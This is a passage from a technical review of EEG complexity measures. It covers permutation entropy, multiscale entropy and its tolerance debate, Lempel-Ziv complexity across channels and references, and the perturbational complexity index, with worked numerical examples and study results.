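Permutation entropy depends on the sampling rate. If a signal reverses direction 40 times a second and is sampled at 250 Hz, 16% of its order-3 patterns contain a reversal, and the rest are steady rises or falls. Permutation entropy is then 0.69, assuming that rises are as common as falls and that the four patterns with a reversal are equally common. At 500 Hz, only 8% of the patterns contain a reversal and the entropy drops to 0.57, although the signal is the same. Doubling the lag at 500 Hz restores the 4-millisecond spacing and the original entropy. Researchers comparing recordings with different sampling rates should therefore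 use lags that are equal in milliseconds.

Permutation entropy, normalized to a scale from 0 to 1, never gets close to 0 in smooth EEG. As the sampling rate rises, nearly all patterns of order 3 become steady rises or falls in equal numbers, and the entropy approaches 1/log₂ 6, or about 0.39. Its usable range is therefore narrower than the full scale.

Long lags can cause aliasing, because they skip samples without first low-pass filtering the signal. If the lag equals one cycle of a regular rhythm, such as 100 milliseconds for a 10 Hz alpha wave, the rhythm has the same voltage at every sample in the pattern. The ranks then depend only on the rest of the signal. A recording with strong, regular alpha could have permutation entropy nearly as high as that of noise at this lag and much lower at others. Trying several lags shows whether a result depends on one particular lag.

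### Multiscale entropy and its shrinking series

Costa, Goldberger and Peng (2002) introduced multiscale entropy for signals such as heart rate in *Multiscale Entropy Analysis of Complex Physiologic Time Series*. They wanted a measure that also reflects structure over longer periods, because single-scale entropy is highest for random signals and can be higher for some diseased heart rhythms than for healthy ones.

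Multiscale entropy divides a signal into non-overlapping windows of s samples, replaces each window with its average and computes sample entropy on the averages. Researchers repeat this for a range of scales, s, and plot entropy against scale. At scale 1, the series is the original signal. At scale 20, a 10-second recording at 250 Hz shrinks from 2,500 samples to 125, each covering 80 milliseconds. Costa and colleagues used heartbeat series of about 20,000 samples, which still leave 1,000 at scale 20.

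Averaging also acts as a crude low-pass filter. At scale 20 the new sampling rate is 12.5 Hz, so the series can represent only frequencies below 6.25 Hz. But averaging does not fully remove faster activity, so a 10 Hz alpha wave keeps about 23% of its amplitude and appears as a 2.5 Hz wave, within the delta band.

The original multiscale entropy method uses the same tolerance r at every scale. Averaging 20 independent samples reduces the standard deviation of white noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. A tolerance of 0.15 standard deviations of the original signal therefore equals 0.67 standard deviations of the averaged one. More samples match, so sample entropy falls even though the averages are just as random as the original samples. The table shows the expected values for 10 seconds of white noise at 250 Hz.

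| Scale | Samples left | Fixed tolerance, in standard deviations of the averaged signal | Sample entropy, fixed tolerance | Three-sample matches, fixed tolerance | Three-sample matches, tolerance recomputed at each scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.15 | 2.47 | 1,880 | 1,880 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.34 | 1.67 | 820 | 75 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.47 | 1.34 | 560 | 18 |
| 20 | 125 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 360 | 4.5 |

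If researchers recompute r from the averaged signal, the true sample entropy stays at 2.47 at every scale, as it should for equally random series. But the estimate at scale 20 then depends on only four or five matches, as the last column shows. The fixed tolerance produced plenty of matches only because it was too wide.

### The argument over the fixed tolerance

Nikulin and Brismar criticised the fixed tolerance in a 2004 comment on the original multiscale paper. In *Standard multiscale entropy reflects neural dynamics at mismatched temporal scales*, Kosciessa, Kloosterman and Garrett (2020) credit the comment with recognising that the tolerance becomes more lenient as averaging removes variance, which makes the entropy of white noise fall steeply across scales and that of pink (1/f) noise fall less. This supports recomputing the tolerance at every scale.

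In their 2005 paper, Costa and colleagues defended the fixed tolerance. They argued that an entropy measure should take account of how much variance survives averaging, because this depends on how the signal is organised in time. White noise loses variance quickly because its neighbouring samples are unrelated. On this view, its falling entropy curve correctly reflects its lack of structure at longer scales.

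The disagreement affects the result that motivated the method, its ranking of correlated noise above white noise at coarse scales. In simulations by Kosciessa and colleagues, the curves for different kinds of noise crossed when the tolerance was fixed but not when it followed the variance at each scale, so the ranking depends on the fixed tolerance. Costa and colleagues are right that the lost variance carries information, but the power spectrum already shows how variance is distributed across frequencies. To find out whether slow activity is irregular, a researcher needs a measure that does not also change with the amount of fast activity.

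Kosciessa and colleagues found that more than 90% of the neuroscience applications they reviewed still used a fixed tolerance despite the 2004 comment.

### Age differences that moved to the wrong time scale

Kosciessa and colleagues first simulated a 10 Hz rhythm added to pink noise. With a fixed tolerance, a strong rhythm lowered entropy even at coarse scales, where averaging had removed the rhythm. This happened because the rhythm increased the overall standard deviation, which raised the tolerance at every scale. With a tolerance recomputed at each scale, the rhythm lowered entropy only at scales fine enough to contain it, which was still a wide range. Band-pass filters, which keep a narrow range of frequencies, confined most of the effect to scales near 10 Hz. Weak rhythms sometimes raised entropy slightly, and Kosciessa and colleagues could not explain why.

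They then analysed three minutes of EEG from 47 younger and 52 older adults who rested with their eyes open. They calculated entropy on 3-second segments sampled at 500 Hz, with m = 2 and r = 0.5. The original method reproduced a well-known pattern in which older adults have higher entropy at fine scales and lower entropy at coarse ones. Some researchers interpret this as a shift from global to local processing in the ageing brain.

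The age difference in coarse-scale entropy depended on the fixed tolerance. When Kosciessa and colleagues recomputed the tolerance at each scale, the correlation between entropy and age group fell from 0.58 to 0.07. Older adults had more high-frequency power, so averaging removed more of their variance and left the fixed tolerance wider relative to what remained. The apparent difference in slow activity therefore came from a difference in fast activity.

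At fine scales, the new tolerance barely changed the effect (0.44 before, 0.45 after). But a fine-scale series contains both slow and fast activity, and slow waves usually have the largest amplitude. When a high-pass filter removed the slow waves, the effect fell to 0.09. Fine-scale entropy also closely followed the aperiodic slope, which is how steeply the non-rhythmic part of the power spectrum falls with frequency. Entropy no longer predicted age group after adjustment for this slope, whereas the slope still did after adjustment for entropy.

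The comparison slightly favours the original method because it uses only the electrodes where that method had found a difference, which tends to inflate the effect sizes under that method. This selection cannot explain the whole collapse at coarse scales, since the fine-scale effect was measured on electrodes selected the same way and did not change with the new tolerance.

Kosciessa and colleagues also made surrogate data with the same power spectrum as each recording but randomised timing. The surrogates showed similar age differences in entropy. When the researchers divided the entropy of the real data by that of the surrogates, no significant age difference remained. The spectrum was therefore enough to produce the age differences, though they acknowledge that a small effect beyond the spectrum is still possible.

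Results were more distinctive when the signals were band-pass filtered into narrower bands. Older adults had higher entropy in the alpha band and lower entropy in the beta band. People with more frequent bursts of a rhythm had lower entropy in the same band. Beta-band entropy did not consistently follow power, so it apparently reflected something about the timing of bursts that average power did not.

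Kosciessa and colleagues also used a filter when they compared 250-millisecond stretches of EEG just inside and just outside bursts of alpha. They wanted to see whether the rest of the signal became more regular during a burst. Entropy fell by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations of the differences during strong bursts, but much of this drop reflected the regular alpha wave itself. After they filtered out 8 to 15 Hz, a drop of 0.5 to 0.6 remained for strong bursts and virtually none for weak ones.

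The participants were awake, but the same effect should occur in comparisons between waking and deep sleep. Suppose averaging removes half the variance of a waking recording but only a tenth of that of a slow-wave recording, and the averaged signals are equally random. With a fixed r of 0.5, sample entropy would be about 0.96 in waking and 1.24 in sleep. *Changes in EEG multiscale entropy and power‐law frequency scaling* found higher coarse-scale entropy in slow-wave sleep, and a fixed tolerance would push the result in that direction. Only a reanalysis with a recomputed tolerance could show how much of the difference remains.

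### Refined and composite variants

Refined multiscale entropy replaces averaging with a sharper low-pass filter and recomputes the tolerance at each scale. The filter reduces the leakage of fast activity into coarser scales, and recomputing the tolerance removes the bias caused by lost variance. Estimates at coarse scales still depend on few matches because neither change adds data.

At scale 20, the averaging windows in multiscale entropy can start at any of the first 20 samples, which gives 20 slightly different series. The original method uses only one of them. Composite multiscale entropy computes sample entropy for each and averages the results, which reduces random error. But if none of the matches in one series still hold when extended by one sample, that series has infinite sample entropy, and so the average is infinite too.

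The refined composite version solves this by adding A and B over all the series before taking the logarithm. In the white-noise example with a recomputed tolerance, the expected number of three-sample matches at scale 20 rises from 4.5 to about 90. The 20 series overlap, so these matches are less informative than 90 independent ones, but an infinite result becomes very unlikely. Adding the counts does not correct the tolerance, which researchers still have to recompute. Kosciessa and colleagues combined the summed counts and the recomputed tolerance with the sharper filter.

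None of these variants makes a coarse scale equivalent to a frequency band. A low-pass filter sets an upper limit on the frequencies at each scale but no lower one, so slow activity influences every scale.

### Pooling short segments

Researchers can also obtain more matches by pooling segments. Grandy and colleagues compute the averages separately within each segment, exclude any stretch that crosses a border between segments, and add up the matches over all segments. In their simulations, the estimates were as accurate as those from a continuous recording with the same number of stretches to compare, even when segments contained only three samples. With segments of 128 samples, they could estimate entropy at scale 20, where each segment contributes six averages. *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* applied a similar procedure to half-second segments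 of EEG.

Pooling assumes that the segments come from the same state, which is reasonable for repeated trials but less so for segments from different parts of the night. But it avoids the false patterns that joining segments creates at their borders.

Grandy and colleagues tested how much EEG they could discard before a known difference between eyes open and eyes closed disappeared. They used recordings from 19 young adults. Their benchmark was every combination of electrode and scale at which the two conditions differed significantly in the full 82 seconds per condition. The ranges below cover different segment lengths.

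| Data per condition | Share of the benchmark differences still detected |
|---|---|
| 41 s | 77–94% |
| 20 s | 68–90% |
| 10 s | 57–65% |
| 5 s | 37–65% |

Using less data mainly caused differences found in the full data to be missed. At least 88% of the comparisons that were non-significant in the full data remained so. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the shorter samples came from the same recordings as the benchmark and so shared its chance features. The study also used a fixed tolerance of r = 0.5, which keeps matches plentiful at coarse scales. With a smaller or recomputed tolerance, fewer differences would probably be detectable in 5 or 10 seconds of data.

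## Electrodes, reference and source reconstruction

Most recordings have dozens of channels, so researchers have to choose which channels to use, which reference to measure each voltage against, and how to combine the channels into one value.

### Averaging channels and joining them

The simplest method is to compute LZ for each channel and average the results, as Liu and colleagues did over 62 electrodes. The average reflects how predictable each channel is on its own, but not how much the channels share. When Schartner and colleagues replaced random channels with copies of the first in a simulation, LZc fell towards zero, whereas an average would have stayed at 1.

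Joining the channels into one string takes account of what they share, but the result depends on the reading order. LZc reads every channel at one time point before moving to the next, but a program can also read the whole first channel, then the whole second one, and so on. It can also give each combination of zeros and ones across the channels its own symbol, so that each time point contributes one symbol instead of one digit per channel.

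The table shows these methods applied to two tiny recordings, using the 1976 rule. In recording A, the second channel is a copy of the first. In recording B, the second channel contains the two halves of the first in the opposite order.

| | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 000101101110 | 000101101110 |
| Channel 2 | 000101101110 | 101110000101 |
| Mean of the single-channel counts | 5 | 5.5 |
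| Joined channel by channel | 6 | 7 |
| Joined time point by time point | 6 | 9 |
| One symbol per time point | 5 | 7 |

When the channels are placed end to end, the algorithm can find the displaced halves in the first channel, so recording B has only one more phrase than recording A. Reading both channels one time point at a time puts an unrelated digit between every two digits of the copy, which hides the repetition and adds three phrases. A wave that reaches one electrode later than another could therefore look more complex in LZc than in a channel-by-channel count. Strings of 24 digits can't show how large the difference would be in a real recording.

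The order of the channels can also change the LZ count. Swapping the two channels of recording B lowers the count from 9 to 8 when the values are read time point by time point, but the count stays at 7 when each time point is a single symbol. Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues (2017), in *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity*, used the second method, called joint LZ, because channel order doesn't affect it. They applied it to synchrony instead of voltage, assigning a 1 to each pair of channels whose rhythms kept a steady phase relationship. Joint LZ was low in seizures and coma but remained high in sleep.

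Twenty channels form 190 pairs, so joint LZ has an alphabet of 2¹⁹⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷, possible symbols. Two minutes of recording at 200 Hz contain only 24,000 time points, and two time points get the same symbol only if each of the 190 pairs has the same value at both. Repeats therefore come mostly from patterns that persist from one sample to the next, which makes the count sensitive to the sampling rate. Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues did not pool their patients' results because the sampling rates differed.

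### The number and position of electrodes

Schartner and colleagues repeated their propofol analysis with 5, 10, 50 and 100 electrodes spread evenly over the scalp. The contrast between waking and unconsciousness was broadly the same as with the original 25.

Propofol lowered LZc with both few and many channels. Varying the number of channels is a demanding test because it changes what LZc measures. Five channels give 12,500 digits in 10 seconds, and a typical phrase in a random string of this length has about 14 digits, which cover nearly three time points. A hundred channels give 250,000 digits and phrases of about 18 digits, which cover less than a fifth of the electrodes at one time point. LZc therefore depends more on how the signals change over time when there are few channels, and more on the pattern across neighbouring electrodes when there are many.

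The researchers also calculated LZc using 25 electrodes from one lobe at a time. In each of the frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, LZc was higher during waking in all seven volunteers, and the difference was large in six. This makes the index practical, since a hospital would not need to cover the whole head, but it also means that LZc could not be used to locate the change within the brain.

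In the same recordings, the average correlation between channels was much higher in unconsciousness than in waking in six of the seven people. The electrodes were therefore recording more similar signals, which helps to explain why the location made so little difference. But this correlation did not differ much between mild sedation and unconsciousness in anyone, whereas LZc did in three people, so greater similarity between channels can explain only part of the drop in LZc.

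Schartner and colleagues also computed the entropy of the patterns across the 25 channels, ignoring their order in time. This entropy fell with a large effect size in as many people as LZc did. However, a 10-second segment has only 2,500 time points for more than 33 million possible patterns, which is very little data for estimating the entropy. Dividing by the value for shuffled data puts the states on a common scale but does not make up for this shortage.

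### Volume conduction and the reference

Volume conduction, the spread of electrical current through the head, tends to lower LZc because it makes nearby channels similar even when the brain activity beneath them is unrelated.

The reference also makes channels more similar to each other. With a single reference electrode, each channel contains the local voltage minus the reference voltage, so any activity at the reference appears in every channel.

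If all the electrodes, including the reference, pick up independent signals of equal variance, any two channels still have a correlation of 0.5. After binarization at the mean, the correlation falls to 0.33 by the arcsine law, so the two channels have the same digit two thirds of the time instead of half. Using the mean of two reference electrodes, such as one behind each ear, lowers the correlation before binarization from 0.5 to 0.33.

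Noise at the reference can affect single-channel LZ and LZc differently. A tense muscle near the reference adds the same irregular signal to every channel, which tends to raise the LZ of each one. But it also makes the channels more alike, so LZc may rise less or even fall.

An average reference subtracts the mean of all electrodes from each one. With 25 independent signals, the resulting correlation between channels is only −0.04. But real signals are not independent, and a slow wave that covers most of the scalp also appears in the average. Subtracting the average weakens the wave where it is strong and adds an inverted copy where it is weak. An average reference may therefore affect anaesthetised recordings more than waking ones.

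The surface Laplacian, which Schartner and colleagues used, removes the reference as well as much of the volume conduction. An electrode and its neighbours all contain the same reference signal, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The subtraction also removes some real, widespread brain activity.

The disadvantage is that each electrode's own noise does not cancel. Suppose five neighbouring electrodes record brain signals that correlate at 0.9, plus independent amplifier noise with 1% of the signals' variance. If we subtract the mean of four electrodes from the fifth, the noise variance rises to 10% of the remaining signal's variance. As the section on symbols showed, even 1% of white noise can noticeably raise the LZ of a smooth signal.

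### Four references compared

*The Effect of Electroencephalogram (EEG) Reference Choice on Information-Theoretic Measures* (Trujillo, Stanfield and Vela, 2017) tested four references on the same 72-channel recordings of 22 students resting with their eyes open and closed. The references were the mean of two electrodes behind the ears (linked mastoids), the average of all electrodes, the surface Laplacian, and an estimate of the voltages relative to a point infinitely far away.

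The study did not use LZ. It measured integration and interaction complexity, which describe how the channels depend on each other:

integration = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)

interaction complexity = H(X) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all other channels)

H(X) is the entropy of all channels together, and H(Xᵢ) is the entropy of channel i. Integration is zero when the channels are independent and grows as they share more information. Interaction complexity is low for independent channels and for nearly identical ones, and peaks in between. LZc, by contrast, is highest for independent random channels.

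The table gives the mean values in bits for activity between 4 and 13 Hz.

| Reference | Complexity, eyes closed | Complexity, eyes open | Integration, eyes closed | Integration, eyes open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked mastoids | 67.2 | 70.9 | 197.8 | 184.8 |
| Average | 69.8 | 74.2 | 179.2 | 167.7 |
| Point at infinity | 69.6 | 74.1 | 181.0 | 168.9 |
| Surface Laplacian | 78.6 | 80.8 | 156.5 | 152.7 |

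Opening the eyes raised complexity and lowered integration with every reference, but the absolute values depended on the reference. Switching from linked mastoids to the Laplacian raised complexity by about 11 bits, while opening the eyes raised it by 2 to 4.5 bits. With the Laplacian, complexity was higher with eyes closed than it was with eyes open under any other reference. A cut-off set with one reference would therefore not be valid with another.

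The choice of reference also changed the size of the effect. Between 14 and 30 Hz, opening the eyes raised complexity by 3.5 to 4.5 bits with the other references but by only 0.7 bits with the Laplacian.

Trujillo and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Laplacian. They made surrogate data by separating each recording into nearly independent components, shifting the components in time to remove any remaining dependence between them, and mixing them back together. In the 14–30 Hz range, only the Laplacian gave complexity values that differed from those of the surrogates. With the other references, mixing independent sources was enough to produce the observed complexity.

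They also simulated 40 sources at the back of the brain, against a background of 148 others, and calculated what the electrodes would record. When the sources depended strongly on each other, all four references correctly showed how complexity changed with integration, and the Laplacian was the most accurate. When the dependence was weak, all four distorted the relationship. The simulation also showed that complexity at the scalp can change in the opposite direction to complexity in the brain. Making the 40 sources stronger raised complexity among the sources themselves but lowered it at the scalp, and this reversal disappeared when the researchers removed the background sources.

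These results support using the Laplacian to separate local sources, but they don't settle which reference is best for comparing states. Opening the eyes may have had a smaller effect with the Laplacian because it removed a false contribution from volume conduction, or because it removed widespread brain activity that really did change. There is also contrary evidence from an earlier comparison by van Putten and Stam, who found a related complexity measure to be lower with a local reference than with the average reference, though their local reference was not a true Laplacian. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with LZc to find out how much the reference affects that measure.

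### PCI step by step

All the measures so far in this section use spontaneous activity, whereas PCI uses the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced PCI to measure how widely the response spreads through the brain and how much it varies from place to place.

The experimenter holds a magnetic coil against the head and delivers about 200 pulses of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) to one spot. In Casali and colleagues' illustrated example, 60 electrodes recorded the responses to these pulses, and 150 responses were clean enough to use. Averaging 150 responses makes activity unrelated to the pulse about 12 times smaller, because random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. PCI uses the first 300 milliseconds of this average.

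Source estimation then converts the electrode voltages into currents across the surface of the brain. There are far more sources than electrodes, so many patterns of current would explain the same voltages. Casali and colleagues used a method that weights the sources and picks the pattern with the smallest total current. This cannot add information to the recording, so the sources estimated from 60 electrodes contain at most 60 independent signals, however many points on the brain's surface are mapped.

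A statistical test then binarizes the signal by comparing each source with its activity before the pulse, rather than by using the signal's mean or median as a threshold. A source gets a 1 whenever its current is larger than chance would explain, and a 0 otherwise. The result is a table with a row for each source and a column for each moment.

The program then sorts the rows by their total significant activity. Sorting puts silent sources next to each other, so the zeros form large blocks that LZ can encode with few phrases. This helps explain why PCI values are lower than LZc values.

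Finally, the program counts the phrases and divides the count by a reference value that includes the entropy of the proportion of ones, as in the H₀ correction. This entropy is 0.72 bits if 20% of the table is ones and 0.14 bits if 2% is. A small response therefore scores low because its ones occur close together in space and time, not simply because it has few of them. A few ones scattered at random would score near 1, so PCI is meaningful only if the pulse produces a clear response. Casali and colleagues warn that the values may be inaccurate if the coil is over damaged cortex.

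In one awake volunteer, a pulse produced a response that spread through several areas at different times, and PCI was 0.51. The same pulse in deep sleep produced a brief local response with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse in deep sleep produced a slow wave across most of the cortex, but many areas responded in the same way at the same time, and PCI was only 0.23.

### PCI values and the cut-off

Casali and colleagues computed PCI for 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries, many of them in several sessions.

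| Group | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, intermediate propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| Healthy, deep sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Healthy, unresponsive under midazolam, xenon or propofol | 0.12–0.31 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious (6 patients) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state (6 patients) | 0.37–0.52 |
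| Locked-in: aware but able to move only the eyes (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |

In healthy people, the lowest waking value was 0.13 above the highest unconscious value. The stimulated area, the strength of the pulse and opening the eyes had no significant effect on the waking values. But the gap between unresponsive and minimally conscious patients was only 0.01. Changing a step in the pipeline could shift the values by more than 0.01 without affecting the separation in healthy people.

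Casarotto and colleagues (2016) calibrated a PCI cut-off on 150 people who could say, immediately or after waking, whether they had been conscious, including people who had dreamed or received ketamine. It classified all of them correctly. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* reports that researchers generally consider a person unconscious if their PCI is below 0.31. Of the minimally conscious patients, 94% scored above the cut-off, as did 9 of 43 unresponsive patients. Those nine had a better chance of recovery, which suggests that at least some of their high scores were not errors.

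The researchers classified each patient by the highest PCI from any session. This is sensible because a single session may miss a working part of the brain or a period of better arousal, but it makes the result depend on the number of sessions. If an unconscious patient had a 5% chance of exceeding the cut-off in one session, the chance of exceeding it at least once in four independent sessions would be 19%.

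Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, compared PCI with several measures of spontaneous EEG, including LZ, in people awake and under ketamine, propofol or xenon. PCI, their benchmark, was 100% accurate in telling whether people later reported an experience but 87% accurate in telling anaesthesia from wakefulness, because people under ketamine may report vivid experiences. Breyton and colleagues conclude that suitable measures of spontaneous activity can also help to assess consciousness, without a magnetic pulse. For the comparison with PCI, they divided LZ by the length of the recording in minutes. Like dividing by the number of digits, this does not fully remove the effect of length if the recordings differ in length.

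### PCI without source estimation

Source estimation is slow, requires many electrodes and a model of the head, and makes PCI hard to apply to other recordings, such as those from electrodes inside the brain. A later version of the index, PCI-ST (for "state transitions"), avoids these limits by working directly on the electrode signals. Unlike the original PCI, it also does not binarize the signal at a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold works less well at the scalp because fast waves there are often superimposed on slower, larger ones, so the threshold misses many of the fast ones.

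PCI-ST is calculated from the average response to the pulse. Principal component analysis combines the channels into a smaller set of uncorrelated signals, called components. The method keeps the components that account for most of the response and stand out clearly from the activity before the pulse. For each one, it measures how far apart the voltages are at every pair of moments and marks the pairs that differ by more than a chosen distance. It then counts the transitions, which are changes in the marking from one moment to the next. It does the same for the period before the pulse, tries many distances, and keeps the one at which the transitions in the response most outnumber those before the pulse. PCI-ST is the sum of these differences over all the components kept.

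The developers tested both versions on 382 sessions from 108 healthy people. The area under the ROC curve for separating conscious from unconscious sessions was 0.998 for PCI-ST and 0.995 for the original PCI. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.82, so they shared about two thirds of their variance. Part of that agreement arises because both versions detect the large difference between conscious and unconscious sessions, so the correlation within wakefulness alone could be lower.

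PCI-ST and the original PCI mostly agreed in patients. PCI-ST identified 45 of 49 minimally conscious patients. Among the unresponsive patients, it gave high scores to all 9 whose original PCI had been high and to 4 of the other 34. The mean PCI-ST was about 48 in healthy wakefulness and 14 in sleep and anaesthesia, so PCI-ST needs its own cut-off.

PCI-ST was also easier to test with different settings. Reducing the sampling rate from 725 to 200 Hz did not significantly change the average values. Using 19 electrodes instead of 60 lowered the scores but separated conscious from unconscious states almost as well. With 8 electrodes, the average waking score was 28% lower, although the area under the ROC curve was still 0.992. The developers therefore set a separate cut-off for each number of electrodes.

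Adding pulses raised the waking scores, up to about 150 pulses, but barely changed the scores in sleep and anaesthesia. Averaging over more pulses brings out weak, consistent responses, which were present mainly in wakefulness. A patient who tolerates only 50 pulses could therefore score too low against a cut-off based on 200 pulses.

### Cleaning the response to a magnetic pulse

Casali and colleagues argue that noise and muscle activity have little influence on PCI. This is true of muscle activity that occurs at random times, because averaging across trials removes most of it. But the pulse creates a large electrical artefact and makes scalp muscles twitch. These artefacts occur at the same time in every trial, so averaging preserves them and researchers have to remove them separately.

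There is no standard way to clean TMS–EEG recordings. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, compares published cleaning pipelines and finds that the steps and their order vary considerably. Some pipelines remove muscle artefacts with one or two rounds of ICA. Others use SSP-SIR, which removes the artefact's spatial pattern and uses a model of the head to correct the distortion this causes.

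*Motor imagery affects both cortical and spinal circuitry* describes an earlier comparison of four pipelines on the same data. The responses differed in size and shape during the first 100 milliseconds but were highly correlated after that. The paper also cites a test on artificial data, where the true response was known, that found substantial differences between cleaning methods.

The early differences matter for PCI because Casali and colleagues found that the curves for conscious and unconscious people moved apart fastest between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the pulse. About half of that period falls within the part of the response that depends most on cleaning.

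More reassuringly, *Transcranial Evoked Potentials Can Be Reliably Recorded with Active Electrodes* reached similar conclusions about the agreement between two types of electrode whether its first cleaning step was SSP-SIR or ICA. However, the study did not formally compare the two pipelines with each other.

The problem in the later part of the response is that the brain also reacts to the coil's click and its tap on the scalp. *Toward clinical translation of TMS-EEG* warns that the waves around 100 and 180 milliseconds are especially vulnerable to this, and that head models may be unreliable in patients with brain lesions. It recommends choosing the cleaning method for each situation instead of ranking the methods. That is reasonable advice for measuring a particular wave, but hospitals that use a PCI cut-off must all clean their data in a comparable way.

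None of these comparisons shows how PCI changes. It could rise if remaining muscle artefacts add activity with its own timing, or fall if removing too many components leaves fewer independent signals. PCI-ST may be particularly sensitive to such removal because it sums the transitions over components. A direct test would be to compute both versions of PCI after each cleaning method and count the patients whose scores cross the cut-off.

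### From single neurons to the scalp

A scalp electrode records the summed activity of very many neurons, and summing strengthens the activity they share relative to their independent activity. If 10,000 neurons produce signals of equal variance and any two have a correlation of only 0.01, the independent parts largely cancel and the shared part accounts for 99% of the variance of the sum. The complexity of the summed signal then reflects how irregular the shared activity is, and almost nothing can be inferred from it about how irregularly each neuron behaves.

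Abásolo, Simons and colleagues (2015), in *Lempel-Ziv complexity of cortical activity during sleep and waking in rats*, compared the two scales with the same electrodes. They implanted fine wires in the frontal cortex of 11 rats and recorded both the spikes of nearby neurons and the local field potential, a slower voltage that many cells around the electrode produce together. They cut the recordings into 4-second segments, computed LZ with the 1976 rule, and divided the result by N/log₂ N.

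For the field potential, LZ was much lower in non-REM sleep than in waking or REM sleep. Spikes needed no threshold for the LZ calculation, because each 2-millisecond window either contained a spike or did not. Their LZ was also lowest in non-REM sleep, and it was higher in waking than in REM sleep.

The spike result may largely reflect how often the neurons fired, since firing rates followed a similar pattern. At 6 spikes a second, roughly the average in these rats' non-REM sleep, only 1.2% of the windows contain a spike, so the entropy rate cannot exceed 0.09 bits per digit. At 8 spikes a second the limit is 0.12 bits, about a quarter higher, and dividing by N/log₂ N does not correct for this difference. Comparing the data with shuffled spike trains would have shown whether the order of the spikes also changed.

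Firing rate does not fully explain LZ, though. Abásolo and colleagues also examined 50 individual neurons in six of the rats. LZ rose with firing rate in most cells with narrow spikes, but the relationship was much weaker in the two other cell types, and some neurons had a lower LZ when they fired more. At such low firing rates, more spikes raise the maximum possible LZ, so the spikes of the neurons whose LZ fell must have become more regular or more clustered. These differences are not visible in an average over all the neurons or in the field potential.

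The field potential itself changed with the depth of sleep. LZ fell by about 20% over the first minutes of a non-REM episode as slow-wave power doubled. After Abásolo and colleagues had kept the rats awake for four hours, LZ was low at the start of sleep and gradually rose. It was still 12% lower in early sleep than in late sleep when they compared segments with the same slow-wave power. They suggest that LZ may reflect changes in the connections between neurons that slow-wave power does not. But they matched only the power below 4 Hz, and LZ also depends on faster activity, which may have differed between early and late sleep.

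LZ also varied less between animals than power did. During sleep deprivation, its standard deviation across rats was 5.6% of the mean, compared with 29% for power between 2 and 6 Hz. Abásolo and colleagues see this as an advantage for comparing individuals, since LZ does not depend on the signal's absolute amplitude. A fair comparison would also account for how much each measure changes between states, because LZ has a narrower range.

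Recordings from inside the human brain fall between these two scales. PCI-ST's developers applied it to nine patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted before surgery. Small electrical pulses through these electrodes replaced the magnetic coil, which avoided its click and its tap on the scalp. PCI-ST was lower in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness at all 42 stimulation sites, by 46.5% on average.

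Unlike the scalp studies, these recordings also showed substantial differences between stimulation sites within the same person. Some brain circuits may respond in more complex ways than others, and signals from the scalp may blur the difference. But each patient had electrodes in only a few regions, so a site could also score low because its response travelled to regions without electrodes.

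## Complexity, autocorrelation and the slope of the power spectrum

Filters, muscle noise and reference electrodes change LZ largely because they change how a signal's power is spread over frequencies. Deep sleep and propofol also change this spread, so some researchers suspect that the fall in LZ in these states mostly reflects the change in the power spectrum. Montoya and colleagues argue that, for typical EEG recordings, LZ may capture no more than standard measures of correlation over time. If so, LZ could still distinguish waking from anaesthesia, but a lower score would not be separate evidence that the brain has a smaller repertoire of activity.

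### Why the spectrum might be enough

The autocorrelation function gives the correlation between a signal and a copy of itself delayed by one sample, two samples and so on. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of this function, so either one determines the other. Both leave out phase, which is how the waves at different frequencies line up in time.

If a signal is Gaussian and stationary, its phases are random and carry no information. The autocorrelation function then fixes the probability of every possible sequence of voltages. It therefore also fixes the entropy rate, both of the voltages and of the binary string that a median threshold makes from them. For the voltages there is an exact formula. The share of the variance that remains unpredictable, even to someone who knows the signal's whole past, is

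exp(mean of ln S(f)) / mean of S(f)

where S(f) is the power at frequency f and both means run over all frequencies up to the Nyquist frequency. The share is 1 for white noise and falls as the power becomes concentrated at a few frequencies. At a fixed variance, each fourfold drop in the share lowers the entropy rate by 1 bit per sample.

In *Evaluating and Comparing Measures of Aperiodic Neural Activity* (2024), Donoghue, Hammonds and colleagues say they know of no exact formula for the LZ of such noise. The arcsine law and the Markov formula still give an upper limit for the LZ of the binary string. The table applies them to Gaussian noise sampled at 1,000 Hz, whose power is constant below 1 Hz and falls as 1/fˢ from 1 to 500 Hz. A larger slope s means a steeper spectrum.

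| Slope | Unpredictable share of variance | Correlation between successive voltages | Upper limit on entropy rate (bits per digit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.996 | 0.18 |

A change of slope alone can therefore move LZ across most of its scale.

Signals that are not Gaussian can break this link. Suppose a binary string consists of blocks of three digits, where the first two are coin tosses and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two digits in the string are independent, so the autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero lag and the spectrum is flat, like that of white noise. But the first two digits of each block determine the third, which lowers the entropy rate from 1 bit per digit to 0.67. If the string is long enough, LZ would distinguish it from white noise even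 though the two have the same spectrum.

EEG is neither exactly Gaussian nor exactly stationary. How much of its LZ the spectrum explains is therefore a question for measurement.

### A near-perfect relation in simulations

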